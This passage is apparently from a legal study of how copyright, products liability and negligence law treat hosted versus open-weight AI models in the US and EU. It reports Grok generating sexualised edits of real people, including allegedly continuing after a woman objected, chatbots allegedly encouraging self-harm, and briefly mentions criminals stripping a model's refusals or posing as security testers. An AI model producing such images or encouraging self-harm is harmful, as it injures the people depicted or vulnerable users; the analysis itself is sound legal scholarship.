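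Stability made a similar argument in England when Getty sued it for trade mark infringement over Stable Diffusion images that included versions of the "Getty Images" or "iStock" watermark. Stability argued that users were responsible for what they generated, but Mrs Justice Smith disagreed, according to PPC Land's *High Court rules Stable Diffusion training does not infringe copyright*. She found infringement for only a small number of images. One finding concerned iStock watermarks from early versions of the model that people used through Stability's website DreamStudio or its API, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

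PPC Land also reports that Stability was not liable for the model's release on the code-sharing site GitHub by CompVis, a university research group, because that release came before Stability's commercial involvement. The ruling therefore does not establish that a company can avoid responsibility for watermarks by offering its own model as a download. The judge also counted technically skilled people who downloaded the model and ran it themselves among the consumers whom a watermark might confuse. Getty had dropped its copyright claim over outputs before the trial ended, so English law has no comparable ruling on who is responsible for a copied photograph.

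### Secondary liability after Cox

If a user infringes, the developer can still face secondary liability for its part in the infringement. This is the main legal risk from outputs for a developer that only publishes weights, and the US Supreme Court greatly reduced that risk in March 2026.

The case concerned Cox, an internet provider with millions of subscribers. A monitoring company had notified it of more than 160,000 instances of apparent piracy, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Music companies argued that Cox had done too little in response, and a lower court's ruling left it facing nearly $1bn in damages, according to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. As Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability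 for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains, a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. The copyright owner can show this intent by proving either that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service "tailored to infringement". Proving that the provider knew some customers were infringing is not enough.

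This rule suits publishers of general-purpose weights. Llama can edit emails and write computer code, so it is hardly tailored to infringement, and a developer that tells users to respect copyright is not inducing them to break it. An open developer is arguably in a better position than Cox, which could have disconnected repeat offenders. Its position is closer to Sony's in 1984, when the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses. Someone who fine-tunes an open image model to draw one studio's cartoon characters, and advertises it for that purpose, would have a much weaker defence.

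*Andersen v. Stability AI* is a prominent test of whether an open-weight developer can be liable for inducing copyright infringement. In 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability over Stable Diffusion. They cited a boast by its then chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the inducement claim proceed, finding it plausible that Stability had designed the model to facilitate infringement.

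After Cox, the artists need evidence that Stability encouraged users to infringe or tailored the model to infringement. The boast is weak evidence of encouragement because it only describes what the model can do. It would be better evidence that the weights contain the artists' pictures. If they do, publishing them could be direct infringement by Stability, and Cox would be no defence.

Cox also helps hosts, but less, because a host can use it only if a court accepts that the user, not the host, made the infringing copy. Hosts also face vicarious liability, a separate American rule that applies to a company that can stop an infringement and profits directly from it, regardless of intent. A host that charges for each image and can refuse any request is much closer to meeting that test than a developer that has given its weights away. In the Llama case, the court dismissed the authors' vicarious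 liability claim at an early stage.

The justices agreed unanimously on the result in Cox but not on how far to narrow the law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have kept liability for materially contributing to infringement, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). Her approach would have left publishers of weights at greater legal risk, particularly if they knew people were using their models to infringe. The majority's narrower rule is now US law, but it does not protect a developer sued in Munich or London.

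### Sexual images made without consent

Copyright owners are usually companies or established authors who can sue over many works at once. When someone turns a photograph into a sexual image, the person pictured relies on different law, such as privacy and the intentional infliction of distress, but also has to decide whom to sue.

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users. In mid-January 2026, X said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. That month Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with xAI's owner Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York. She alleges in her complaint that Grok kept producing sexual images of her after she objected. California's attorney general also demanded that xAI stop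 producing such images.

xAI cannot easily put all the blame on strangers. Its own servers made the images, and it was able to restrict the feature within weeks, which makes it easier to argue that it should have done so earlier. xAI can reply that its users chose the pictures and asked for the edits. It might also invoke Section 230, an American statute that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. That defence is weaker when the service's own model has created the image. In the formula, xAI combined a weak filter with a high chance of being responsible, which is the worst position for a host.

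"Nudify" tools can be built from open weights. Somebody fine-tunes a downloadable image model on pornography, and a website charges people to upload a photograph of a woman and get back a nude version. When San Francisco's city attorney sued over 16 such sites in August 2024, he named the operators as defendants, not the developers of the underlying models. A developer can argue that it neither made the image nor knew of it, and that others altered the model and chose how to use it. That argument would be weaker if the developer had promoted the model for making sexual images of real people or trained it on such images.

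Whether a victim receives compensation can depend on whether the image came from a hosted model or from open weights. xAI is a large company with a known address, while the people behind a nudify site may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 lets victims demand that social networks and similar platforms remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours. That duty falls on any covered platform where the image appears, but not on a developer that has only published the weights used to make it. Liability for these images therefore gives developers a strong reason to release weights instead of hosting a model, even though the harm to the victim is the same and only a host can prevent further images.

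### Indemnities and "as is" terms

A business that publishes a model's output can also be sued over it, so it wants to know who will pay. Many hosted providers offer an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer if somebody sues over the output. Microsoft and OpenAI began offering indemnities to business customers in 2023. According to Reed Smith, providers typically require the customer to use their built-in filters or guardrails. An indemnity therefore gives customers a financial reason to leave safeguards on.

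Indemnifying customers against copyright claims adds to the host's legal exposure, but the host can charge for the indemnity and use filters to reduce its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a customer has a 0.1% chance each year of losing a copyright claim worth $2m. The indemnity then costs the host an expected $2,000 a year per customer, not counting legal fees. If a filter prevents 90% of those claims, the expected cost falls to $200.

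Open-weight developers usually offer no guarantees. Many release their models "as is" under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. Reed Smith gives the modified MIT licence for Moonshot's Kimi models as another example. A business that runs such a model itself may have no indemnity for infringing, harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory output, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*. It also becomes responsible for maintaining safeguards, and may unintentionally weaken the protection against copying if it fine-tunes the model.

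These terms protect the developer against claims from its users but not from outsiders. A novelist whose book the model reproduces has never accepted the licence, and neither has a woman whose photograph a user has altered with it. The licence therefore doesn't limit their right to sue the developer, and whether they win depends on the rules about direct and secondary liability.

A business can also get some protection with an open model. Cooley notes that companies hosting other developers' models may offer it by contract. The Apache licence expressly allows anyone who redistributes the model to sell an indemnity, but only on their own behalf. The hosting company then has both the legal risk of the outputs and the ability to filter them, while the original developer has neither.

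## When a released model counts as a product

Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer was careless. Products liability can remove that requirement, but only if the model is a product and the developer supplied it commercially. Hosted access easily meets the commercial test when customers pay for it, but it looks more like a service than a product. People can download weights, keep them and build them into other things, so weights look more like a product, but they may not meet the commercial test if the developer gave them away.

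American courts have not settled how either test applies to open weights. European Union law is clearer. Under a directive that applies from 9 December 2026, software is a product whether people download it or use it over the internet, and a company cannot avoid liability just by charging nothing.

### Products and defects in American law

American courts developed products liability for physical goods. Until the early 20th century, people could usually sue only the business that had sold them the product (Sharkey, *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Cars and then mass production made this rule look inadequate, and courts began holding manufacturers liable for defective products even when the manufacturer had taken all reasonable care. A typical case concerned a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack.

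American law now recognises three kinds of defect:

- **Manufacturing defect:** the item differs from its blueprint, as the cracked bottle did.
- **Design defect:** the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous.
- **Failure to warn:** the maker did not tell users about a risk that was not obvious.

Strict liability matters most for manufacturing defects, which downloaded weights almost never have because every copy is identical to the original. For design defects, most courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and for warnings they ask whether the maker acted reasonably. Both are close to a test of whether the maker was careful, so treating a model as a product helps a claimant less than the term "strict liability" suggests.

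A claimant can benefit if a released model counts as a product. Under a California jury instruction quoted in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), the claimant has to prove that the product's design was a substantial factor in the harm. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, thinks the design test suits AI models badly. Training finds a model's weights through automated trial and error, so a dangerous tendency may be one nobody designed. The real complaint may be that the developer tested too little, and a jury that has to consider "an alternative design" could overlook it. The test also fits poorly when a host's employees overlook signs of misuse, because their mistake is not a defect in the model and a claimant would need to rely on negligence law instead.

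### The Garcia ruling

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. She held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as a missing age check, rather than the ideas and expressions in its conversations. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component.

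The ruling came before anyone had proved the facts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Ramakrishnan calls the case the first major tort suit about chatbots built on general-purpose models, but describes the law as unsettled. Courts have disagreed about other software too. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated some design features of social media platforms as products, while a California state judge decided that such platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue.

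Garcia's case concerned a hosted service, so it offers little direct guidance on a file of weights. A developer that publishes only weights provides no age checks or reporting buttons, and any harm would come through the model's answers. The developer could argue that those answers are ideas and expressions. A claimant could reply that a trained tendency to encourage suicidal users is a property of the model, whatever words it uses in a given answer.

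Sharkey argues that AI should count as a product, whether or not it is tangible or resembles a service, because it can cause harm on a massive scale. Courts drew the line between products and services partly to protect professionals, such as doctors and architects, from strict liability. If courts accept her argument, hosted models and open weights will both be products, and the choice between them will matter mainly for the test of commercial supply.

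### Supply without a sale

Products liability in the United States applies to anyone in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. Ramakrishnan tests this limit on five situations in which a developer has been careless with a model, assuming throughout that a model can be a product.

| What the developer does | Example of the harm | Does products liability apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the weights | An insider steals them and uses the model to kill many people | No |
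| Sends the weights to a government for classified testing | A foreign adversary intercepts them and uses the model to kill many people | No |
| Publishes the weights | A teenager downloads the model, which induces self-harm | Arguably, if the developer had a commercial motive; almost certainly not otherwise |
| Gives a private copy to a trusted tester | A malicious insider at the tester steals and misuses it | No |
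| Uses the model internally as a sales agent on message boards | It validates a man's delusions about his brother, whom he then attacks | No |

Negligence law can apply to all of these cases, because people generally owe each other a duty to take reasonable care. Products liability does not apply to most of them, because the developer has not sold or distributed anything. It probably would apply if the trusted outsider were a paying customer, since selling to a restricted group still counts as a sale.

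Open release is the difficult case. Section 20(b) of the *Restatement of Torts*, a treatise that courts often follow but are not bound by, covers free supply. It treats a business as a commercial distributor if the business provides products to promote their use or "some other commercial activity". A cosmetics company that gives away shampoo, for instance, can still be liable for burns the shampoo causes.

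Some companies have a similar reason to publish weights. They make something cheap or free so that people buy more of what goes with it, a strategy economists call commoditizing the complement. A cloud company can profit from giving models away if free models lead more businesses to rent computers. Ramakrishnan considers it arguable, though not entirely clear, that a release with this motive is a commercial distribution. If the law treated it as one, a company that told its shareholders that open models bring in cloud customers would be giving claimants useful evidence.

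Courts could also extend products liability to non-commercial releases, but this would cover people few would want to hold liable. Everyone in a product's chain of distribution, including retailers, can be liable for its defects. Ramakrishnan imagines a hobbyist who downloads a free model and puts it online in a small application. If the original release counts as distribution despite having no commercial motive, so does the hobbyist's release of the application. Judges could make an exception for hobbyists, but each exception would make the law harder to predict.

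Congress could settle part of this by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal products liability claim for the harm they cause. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. According to Ramakrishnan, state legislatures have also begun to change the liability rules for AI developers, mostly in response to harms such as suicides that chatbots allegedly induced.

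### Software under the new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, including some foreseeable misuse. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

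Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it exclusively for work
- the loss or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes

The Directive therefore does not increase a developer's exposure to claims for copyright infringement. A privacy violation or discrimination alone is not enough for a claim under it either, although someone made ill by a fake sexual image might have one.

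The Directive defines software as a product and lists AI systems as an example of software. This applies whether the software sits on the user's device or runs in the cloud, so a host cannot object that it only provides a service. The status of bare weights is less certain, because the Directive excludes information and "the mere source code of software". A claimant probably has the better argument that weights are a product, especially if the developer also published code for running the model. The developer could argue that weights are only numbers, which do nothing without a program to run them, but the numbers determine what that program does. The Directive also treats the design file for a 3D-printed object as a product, because the file contains the information that a machine needs to make it.

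The main protection for open release is an exclusion for free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". To count as free and open-source, software must let anyone run, copy, study, change and redistribute it. Some open-weight models may not qualify. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

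However, whether a release is commercial matters more than its licence. The Directive covers products only if they are placed on the EU market or put into service there in the course of a commercial activity. A commercial release of weights is therefore covered even if the licence is open and the download is free, while weights released non-commercially fall outside the rules even if their licence is too restrictive to be open source.

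Supply is also commercial if the developer asks for personal data in return and uses them for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. For example, a developer might ask for a name, employer and email address before each download. Using these details only to tell people about security flaws would not make the release commercial, but passing them to the developer's sales team would.

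### Control after release

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control as long as it has "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades".

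A host clearly has that ability. Suppose researchers discover, a year after launch, a phrase that makes a model recommend lethal doses of a common medicine. The host can block the phrase for every user the same day, and it would have trouble explaining a failure to do so.

A developer that publishes weights can release a corrected version, so on a literal reading it also has control. But the Directive's introductory text says that liability for missing security updates should not apply if supplying or installing them is beyond the manufacturer's control, for example when an owner fails to install an update. This suggests that a developer that publishes a correction is in a much better position than one that ignores the problem, even if most users keep the old weights. The Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a commercial developer that stops providing them takes a legal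 risk.

Control also affects another defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after release, the relevant time can extend beyond release. New research on how models fail can therefore weaken a host's defence, while an open developer can argue that its control ended with publication. States that already exclude this defence may keep doing so, as Finland will, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). States may add new exclusions only for specific categories of products, and only if the public interest justifies them.

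In both respects the Directive favours open release over hosting, but only modestly, because a host that fixes problems quickly gives people fewer reasons to sue. An open developer may face claims for years over a defect present at release that it can no longer remove, though claims generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market.

### Evidence and burden of proof

An injured person seldom knows how a developer trained or tested its model. Under the Directive, claimants who can show that their case is plausible may obtain relevant evidence from the developer, subject to protection for trade secrets. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must presume that a product is defective in three situations:

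- The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The Directive mentions AI here, and does not require a claimant to explain a model's inner workings or how they make the case hard to prove. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden plan to use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions.

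These rules expose a host more than an open developer. The host may have records of both the conversation that preceded an injury and its staff's discussion of earlier complaints. A developer that only published weights has its training records and test results, but no record of the conversation to disclose. However, the claimant's expert can download the same weights and try to reproduce the failure.

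The Directive prohibits contract terms that limit or exclude either developer's liability to an injured person. An "as is" licence therefore does not protect the developer in Europe, even against an injured user who accepted it.

### Where and when the new rules apply

The original text of Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old law continued only for products placed there before that date. Neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. In May 2026 the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

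Weights that a company publishes before the new rules apply stay under the 1985 rules for as long as people use them unchanged, unless courts treat each later download as a new product. Those rules left it disputed whether software was a product at all. Hosted models will probably come under the new rules sooner, because hosts update their models often and an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release.

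A directive also needs national laws to put it into effect, because people cannot normally enforce it directly against a company. At least five of the 27 member states have passed such laws:

- Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026)
- Lithuania, according to Reed Smith
- Germany, where parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*

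Wolf Theiss reported that Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania still had only drafts or bills in late November. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain in late summer. Delay may not protect developers for long. Bulgaria's draft, for example, would apply retroactively if parliament adopted it after the deadline.

The EU withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability in early 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's centrist parties were divided in October 2026 over whether to revive such rules. For now, the Product Liability Directive is the EU's main source of liability without fault for harm from AI.

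### A university, a cloud company and a medical device maker

Suppose a university publishes a language model's weights on a public site, charges nothing and collects no personal data. In the United States, the university would almost certainly not be a commercial distributor. Under the EU Directive, putting open-source software on an open repository does not place it on the market unless done in the course of a commercial activity, and non-profit organisations are presumed in principle to act outside business. The university would be more exposed to liability if it published the model to win customers for a company it owned.

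A cloud company might publish equally good weights under the same licence, hoping that businesses will pay to run the model on its servers, roughly as Alibaba does with Qwen. The EU rules probably apply, because free supply counts if it is part of a commercial activity. They would cover even a person who downloaded the weights and never became a customer. In the United States, the answer depends on whether a court treats the model as a product and accepts the argument from section 20(b). If the company hosted the model without publishing it, it would still be supplying a product in the EU. Products liability therefore gives European universities a much stronger reason to prefer open release than it gives companies.

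In the third case, a firm downloads another organisation's open model, fine-tunes it on hospital records and sells software that recommends drug doses. The software recommends ten times the right dose, and a patient suffers permanent injury. The firm is the manufacturer of the finished product and is liable under the Directive even if the fault lies in the model it downloaded.

Whether the patient can also claim from the developer depends on how it supplied the model. If the university published the weights non-commercially, the patient can claim only from the firm. If the cloud company published them, it may be liable as the maker of a defective component, and the patient could then recover the full amount from either company. If the damages were €1m and the medical firm had only €200,000 left, the cloud company might have to pay the other €800,000, although it had earned nothing from the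 firm. A developer whose free model ends up in hundreds of start-ups' products could be liable for damages that those start-ups can't pay.

The component-maker defence limits this risk. The developer is not liable if it proves that the finished product is defective because of that product's design, or because of instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. An open developer can rarely rely on instructions, since the firm downloaded the model without giving it any, but the design ground could help a great deal. If the firm used a general-purpose chatbot to calculate doses without a simple check against the maximum safe dose, the developer can blame the design of the medical software. Its case would be weaker if the model systematically confused milligrams with micrograms and the firm had no practical way to discover this.

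The developer could also argue that the firm created the defect by fine-tuning the model. Under the Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial only if it increases or changes the danger and the original manufacturer did not foresee the modification in its risk assessment. This gives developers a reason not to document in detail how users might fine-tune away a model's safeguards, since the record may make it harder to argue later that someone who did so had created a new product.

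American law also holds component makers liable in some cases. California's Supreme Court has called them "an integral part of the overall producing and marketing enterprise", and Sharkey infers that a foundation-model developer may be liable if its model is a defective component. She would go further, citing a maritime case in which the US Supreme Court held that a maker of bare-metal turbines could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added. By her analogy, the developer of an image generator might have to warn or add safeguards once it learned that people were fine-tuning the model on child sexual abuse material. The analogy is imperfect because the court limited its rule to equipment that requires the dangerous part, and an image generator works without such material.

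An open developer may struggle to prove the component-maker defence even when it is valid, because the medical firm has the fine-tuning data, the finished software and the records of what the software recommended. A developer that had provided the same model through a fine-tuning API would have the training examples and perhaps the requests, and could use them to show where the error began.

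## Negligence and harm done by people who misuse a model

A model can help a criminal without being defective. An explanation of how a power station's control software works is as useful to someone who wants to break the software as to the engineer who maintains it. The victims of an attack can still sue the developer for negligence, whether or not the model is a product. They have to prove four things:

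- **Duty:** the developer owed them reasonable care.
- **Breach:** it did not take that care.
- **Causation:** its carelessness led to the harm.
- **Damage:** the harm is of a kind that the law compensates.

Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into an electricity company's control system. The attack destroys transformers, cuts off a region's power for a week and leads to deaths in its hospitals. In the hosted version, the criminal opens an account with the developer and gets the model's help by posing as a security tester. In the open version, the criminal downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing, and runs it on rented hardware.

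### Whether the developer owes a duty

Many people have assumed that open-source developers are exempt from the general duty to take reasonable care. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces this assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits by people they had injured. He accepts that giving a model away is generous and benefits society, but thinks the usual reasons for requiring care still apply, just as they do to a free clinic, which has to sterilise its instruments.

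Choi's argument removes openness as a defence, but it does not settle how far a developer must guard against other people's crimes. The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng would protect all developers of general-purpose models, open or hosted. In 2024 he argued that liability should attach only to "specific implementations of technologies designed to meet particular customer needs", as Ramakrishnan reports. Ng's rule would probably still favour open release, because a host's chatbot is an implementation for customers and a file of weights is not. Under his rule, the victim in the open version of the case could sue only the criminal, who may be abroad or penniless.

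Ramakrishnan argues that never holding developers liable for misuse is indefensible, both as law and as policy, but he agrees that liability needs limits. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes sending emails so efficient that a criminal can spread malware more widely. It would be implausible to hold either developer liable merely because its model helped a criminal.

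Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that some courts recognise no duty to prevent other people from doing harm, except in particular circumstances, such as when the defendant had custody of the wrongdoer or actively increased the danger. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. Judges rule this way partly because letting juries second-guess every sale would harm ordinary trade.

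Dangerous materials can lead to a different result. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that an organisation with anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. A model that can only explain how electricity networks operate resembles the car. One that can plan and carry out an attack on a network with little human help is closer to the anthrax, and publishing it looks more like actively increasing the danger.

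Foreseeability also matters, because an unforeseeable crime usually breaks the legal link between the developer and the harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that AI companies will find it hard to call cyberattacks unforeseeable when they have publicly warned about them. Van der Merwe et al. still expect states to disagree, as states have over whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings. Some courts have protected manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, because they thought such liability would harm society or be hard to administer.

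### What reasonable care would have required

A common way to judge whether someone was careless is to compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is how much it would have reduced the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss.

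If the developer hosts the model, the victims will probably argue that it should have watched its customers more closely. Suppose that checking the identity of people who request help with industrial control systems costs $3m a year and reduces the chance of a $20bn attack by 1 in 2,000. The check prevents an expected loss of $10m, which is more than it costs, so a developer that omits it is careless. The dispute would be about one missing check, and the developer could point to all the other checks it had made.

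An open-weight developer cannot check who is using its model, so the victims may argue that it should have hosted the model instead. The burden of that precaution includes what the public loses, such as research that needs the weights and services that small companies could not otherwise afford. If hosting forfeits $50m of public benefit, whether reasonable care requires it depends on how much it reduces the risk of a $20bn attack:

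| Reduction in the chance of an attack | Expected loss avoided | Benefit forfeited by hosting | Does reasonable care require hosting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $2m | $50m | No |
| 1 in 400 | $50m | $50m | Borderline |
| 1 in 200 | $100m | $50m | Yes |

The reduction must reflect marginal risk, the risk that publication adds to what criminals could already do. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that somebody uses the open model for such an attack, but nine in ten such attackers would have succeeded with a rival's model anyway. Hosting then prevents at most one attack in ten, so its benefit falls from $100m to $10m, and reasonable care no longer requires it.

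Marginal risk therefore gives developers a reason to let someone else publish first. Ramakrishnan notes that in April 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark predicted that open Chinese models would match his company's newest model at hacking within a year and a half. Once such models exist, an American developer that publishes a similar one can argue that it has added little danger. The argument is less satisfactory when two developers publish equally capable models on the same day, because each can claim that its own release made no difference to a later attack, even if the attack would have been impossible had neither model been published.

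Publishing a model can also help the people who defend computer systems. If electricity companies could use the open model to find and fix flaws, and so prevent $80m of expected losses from other attacks, the burden of hosting would rise from $50m to $130m. Hosting would then not be justified even if it reduced the risk by 1 in 200. Ramakrishnan expects that publishing models with strong hacking abilities may often become desirable for this reason, though he considers their effect on the balance between attackers and defenders an open question.

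The victims could argue that the developer should have given electricity companies the model three months before everyone else, without arguing that it should never have published the model. If the delay would have cost $5m and halved a 1-in-200 risk, it would have prevented an expected loss of $50m. The developer could then have been careless about the timing of a release that was otherwise reasonable.

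A jury will not have figures this neat. Under a standard California instruction, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, and evidence of what other developers do can be more persuasive than an estimate of a rare event. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry practice as strong evidence of carelessness. Following industry practice is not a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless.

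Choi suggests that courts might instead judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the customs of the profession. Doctors may follow a school of thought that most of their colleagues disagree with. This standard could help open-weight developers considerably, since they could present open release as an established practice with its own precautions. Under the ordinary standard, a jury could decide that publishing a dangerous model was unreasonable no matter how many other developers did the same.

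### Tracing an attack to a model

Even a careless developer is not liable unless its carelessness caused the harm. In the hosted version, the developer may have kept the criminal's account details, payment records and requests. The victims could use these to show that the model wrote the program that shut down the transformers. They would still have to show that requiring an identity check would probably have stopped the criminal, who might have used a false name or found another model.

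The open version is harder because the developer has no record of the attack. Investigators may find malicious code on the electricity company's computers but be unable to tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. If police never seize the criminal's computer, the victims may be unable to identify the model. Even if police find a copy, someone may have fine-tuned it, combined it with other models and passed it on under another name. Van der Merwe and colleagues give a more ordinary example in which a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login and the victim never learns that AI was involved.

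Open models are hard to trace, which gives developers what Ramakrishnan calls a perverse incentive to choose the more dangerous form of release. He thinks negligence law partly counteracts this incentive, because a developer that chooses the riskier option without good reason is more likely to be found careless if the victims do trace the attack to its model.

Courts sometimes relax the rules of proof when they would otherwise defeat a whole category of deserving claims. Ramakrishnan gives several examples:

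- **Missing warnings:** courts may presume that an injured person would have followed a warning that the manufacturer failed to give.
- **The kind of accident risked:** in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), an appeals court held that if an act was careless because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happened, a court may infer that the act caused it.
- **Unidentifiable manufacturers:** women injured by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, often could not discover who had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them claim from manufacturers according to market share.

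The approach in *Zuchowicz* would help the victims of the hosted attack most. An identity check exists to stop criminals from getting this kind of help, so a court could infer that its absence contributed to the attack. The same reasoning could help victims in the open version, but only after they had identified the model. The DES approach addresses identification, but it was applied to interchangeable pills, whereas one open model may be able to attack an electricity network while another cannot. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many criminals use each model. Relaxing the proof required would therefore reduce the open developer's advantage without removing it.

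An open developer can also argue that the criminal's changes to the model broke the legal link between its release and the harm. Choi thinks this argument is stronger when others have retrained a model and it behaves substantially differently from the original. The argument would work well if the criminal had used stolen engineering documents to teach the model about control systems. It would be weak if the criminal had only removed the model's refusals, since developers know that people with modest technical skill can do this.

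### Which losses count

Negligence law mainly compensates death, injury and damage to property, along with financial losses that follow from them. The electricity company could claim for its transformers, and the dead patients' families could claim for the deaths. A shop forced to close for a week would usually get nothing for its lost sales, because courts often reject claims for purely economic loss for fear that they would have no natural limit. A minority of courts allow such claims when the group of victims is identifiable.

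Under this rule, a developer might not be liable for most of the cost of an infrastructure attack. If the $20bn loss consisted of $4bn in deaths, injuries and damaged property and $16bn in lost business, victims could usually recover only the $4bn. Judges also sometimes find ways to limit liability for very large disasters, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. But a jury can add punitive damages if the developer knew of a substantial risk and consciously disregarded it. These rules are the same for hosted access and open weights.

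### The case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence is too weak for the most advanced AI and that developers should sometimes be strictly liable, even if they were careful. American law applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, as well as to products.

Weil's argument relies on an economic distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A lorry driver who drives well but takes a longer route for the scenery exposes more pedestrians to danger, yet hardly any judge would let a jury call that choice negligent. Strict liability would make the driver pay for the extra risk. Similarly, Weil thinks a careful developer could escape negligence liability for releasing a model that nobody knows how to make safe. He adds that models are so opaque that victims may be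 unable to prove that more testing would have prevented their injuries.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the release itself as careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case about a stray cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, nobody should play there. Ramakrishnan also points to ways courts have helped claimants who face similar difficulties with proof.

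His reply is convincing for plainly unjustified releases, but less so when a developer releases six slightly risky models a year and five would have been enough. A jury that hears about one attack is unlikely to consider whether the sixth release was worthwhile, whereas strict liability would make the developer consider this itself.

The main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but capture few of the benefits. This matters most for open release. Suppose a model would bring society $100m of benefits and $30m of expected harm. A host might collect $40m of the benefits in fees, while an open-weight developer might gain only $10m through its reputation and sales of other services. If both had to pay for all the harm, the host would make $10m and the open developer would lose $20m. The open developer would keep its model private, even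 though releasing it would make society $70m better off. Under negligence law, it could publish the model without paying for that harm if it took reasonable care.

Weil would deal with this by subsidising AI development that benefits other people. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could design such subsidies for a technology with so many uses. He argues that even a generously subsidised developer would have reason to make its model refuse any request for code that someone might misuse, because it would pay for the misuse and gain little from the legitimate uses. He also points out that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their supply.

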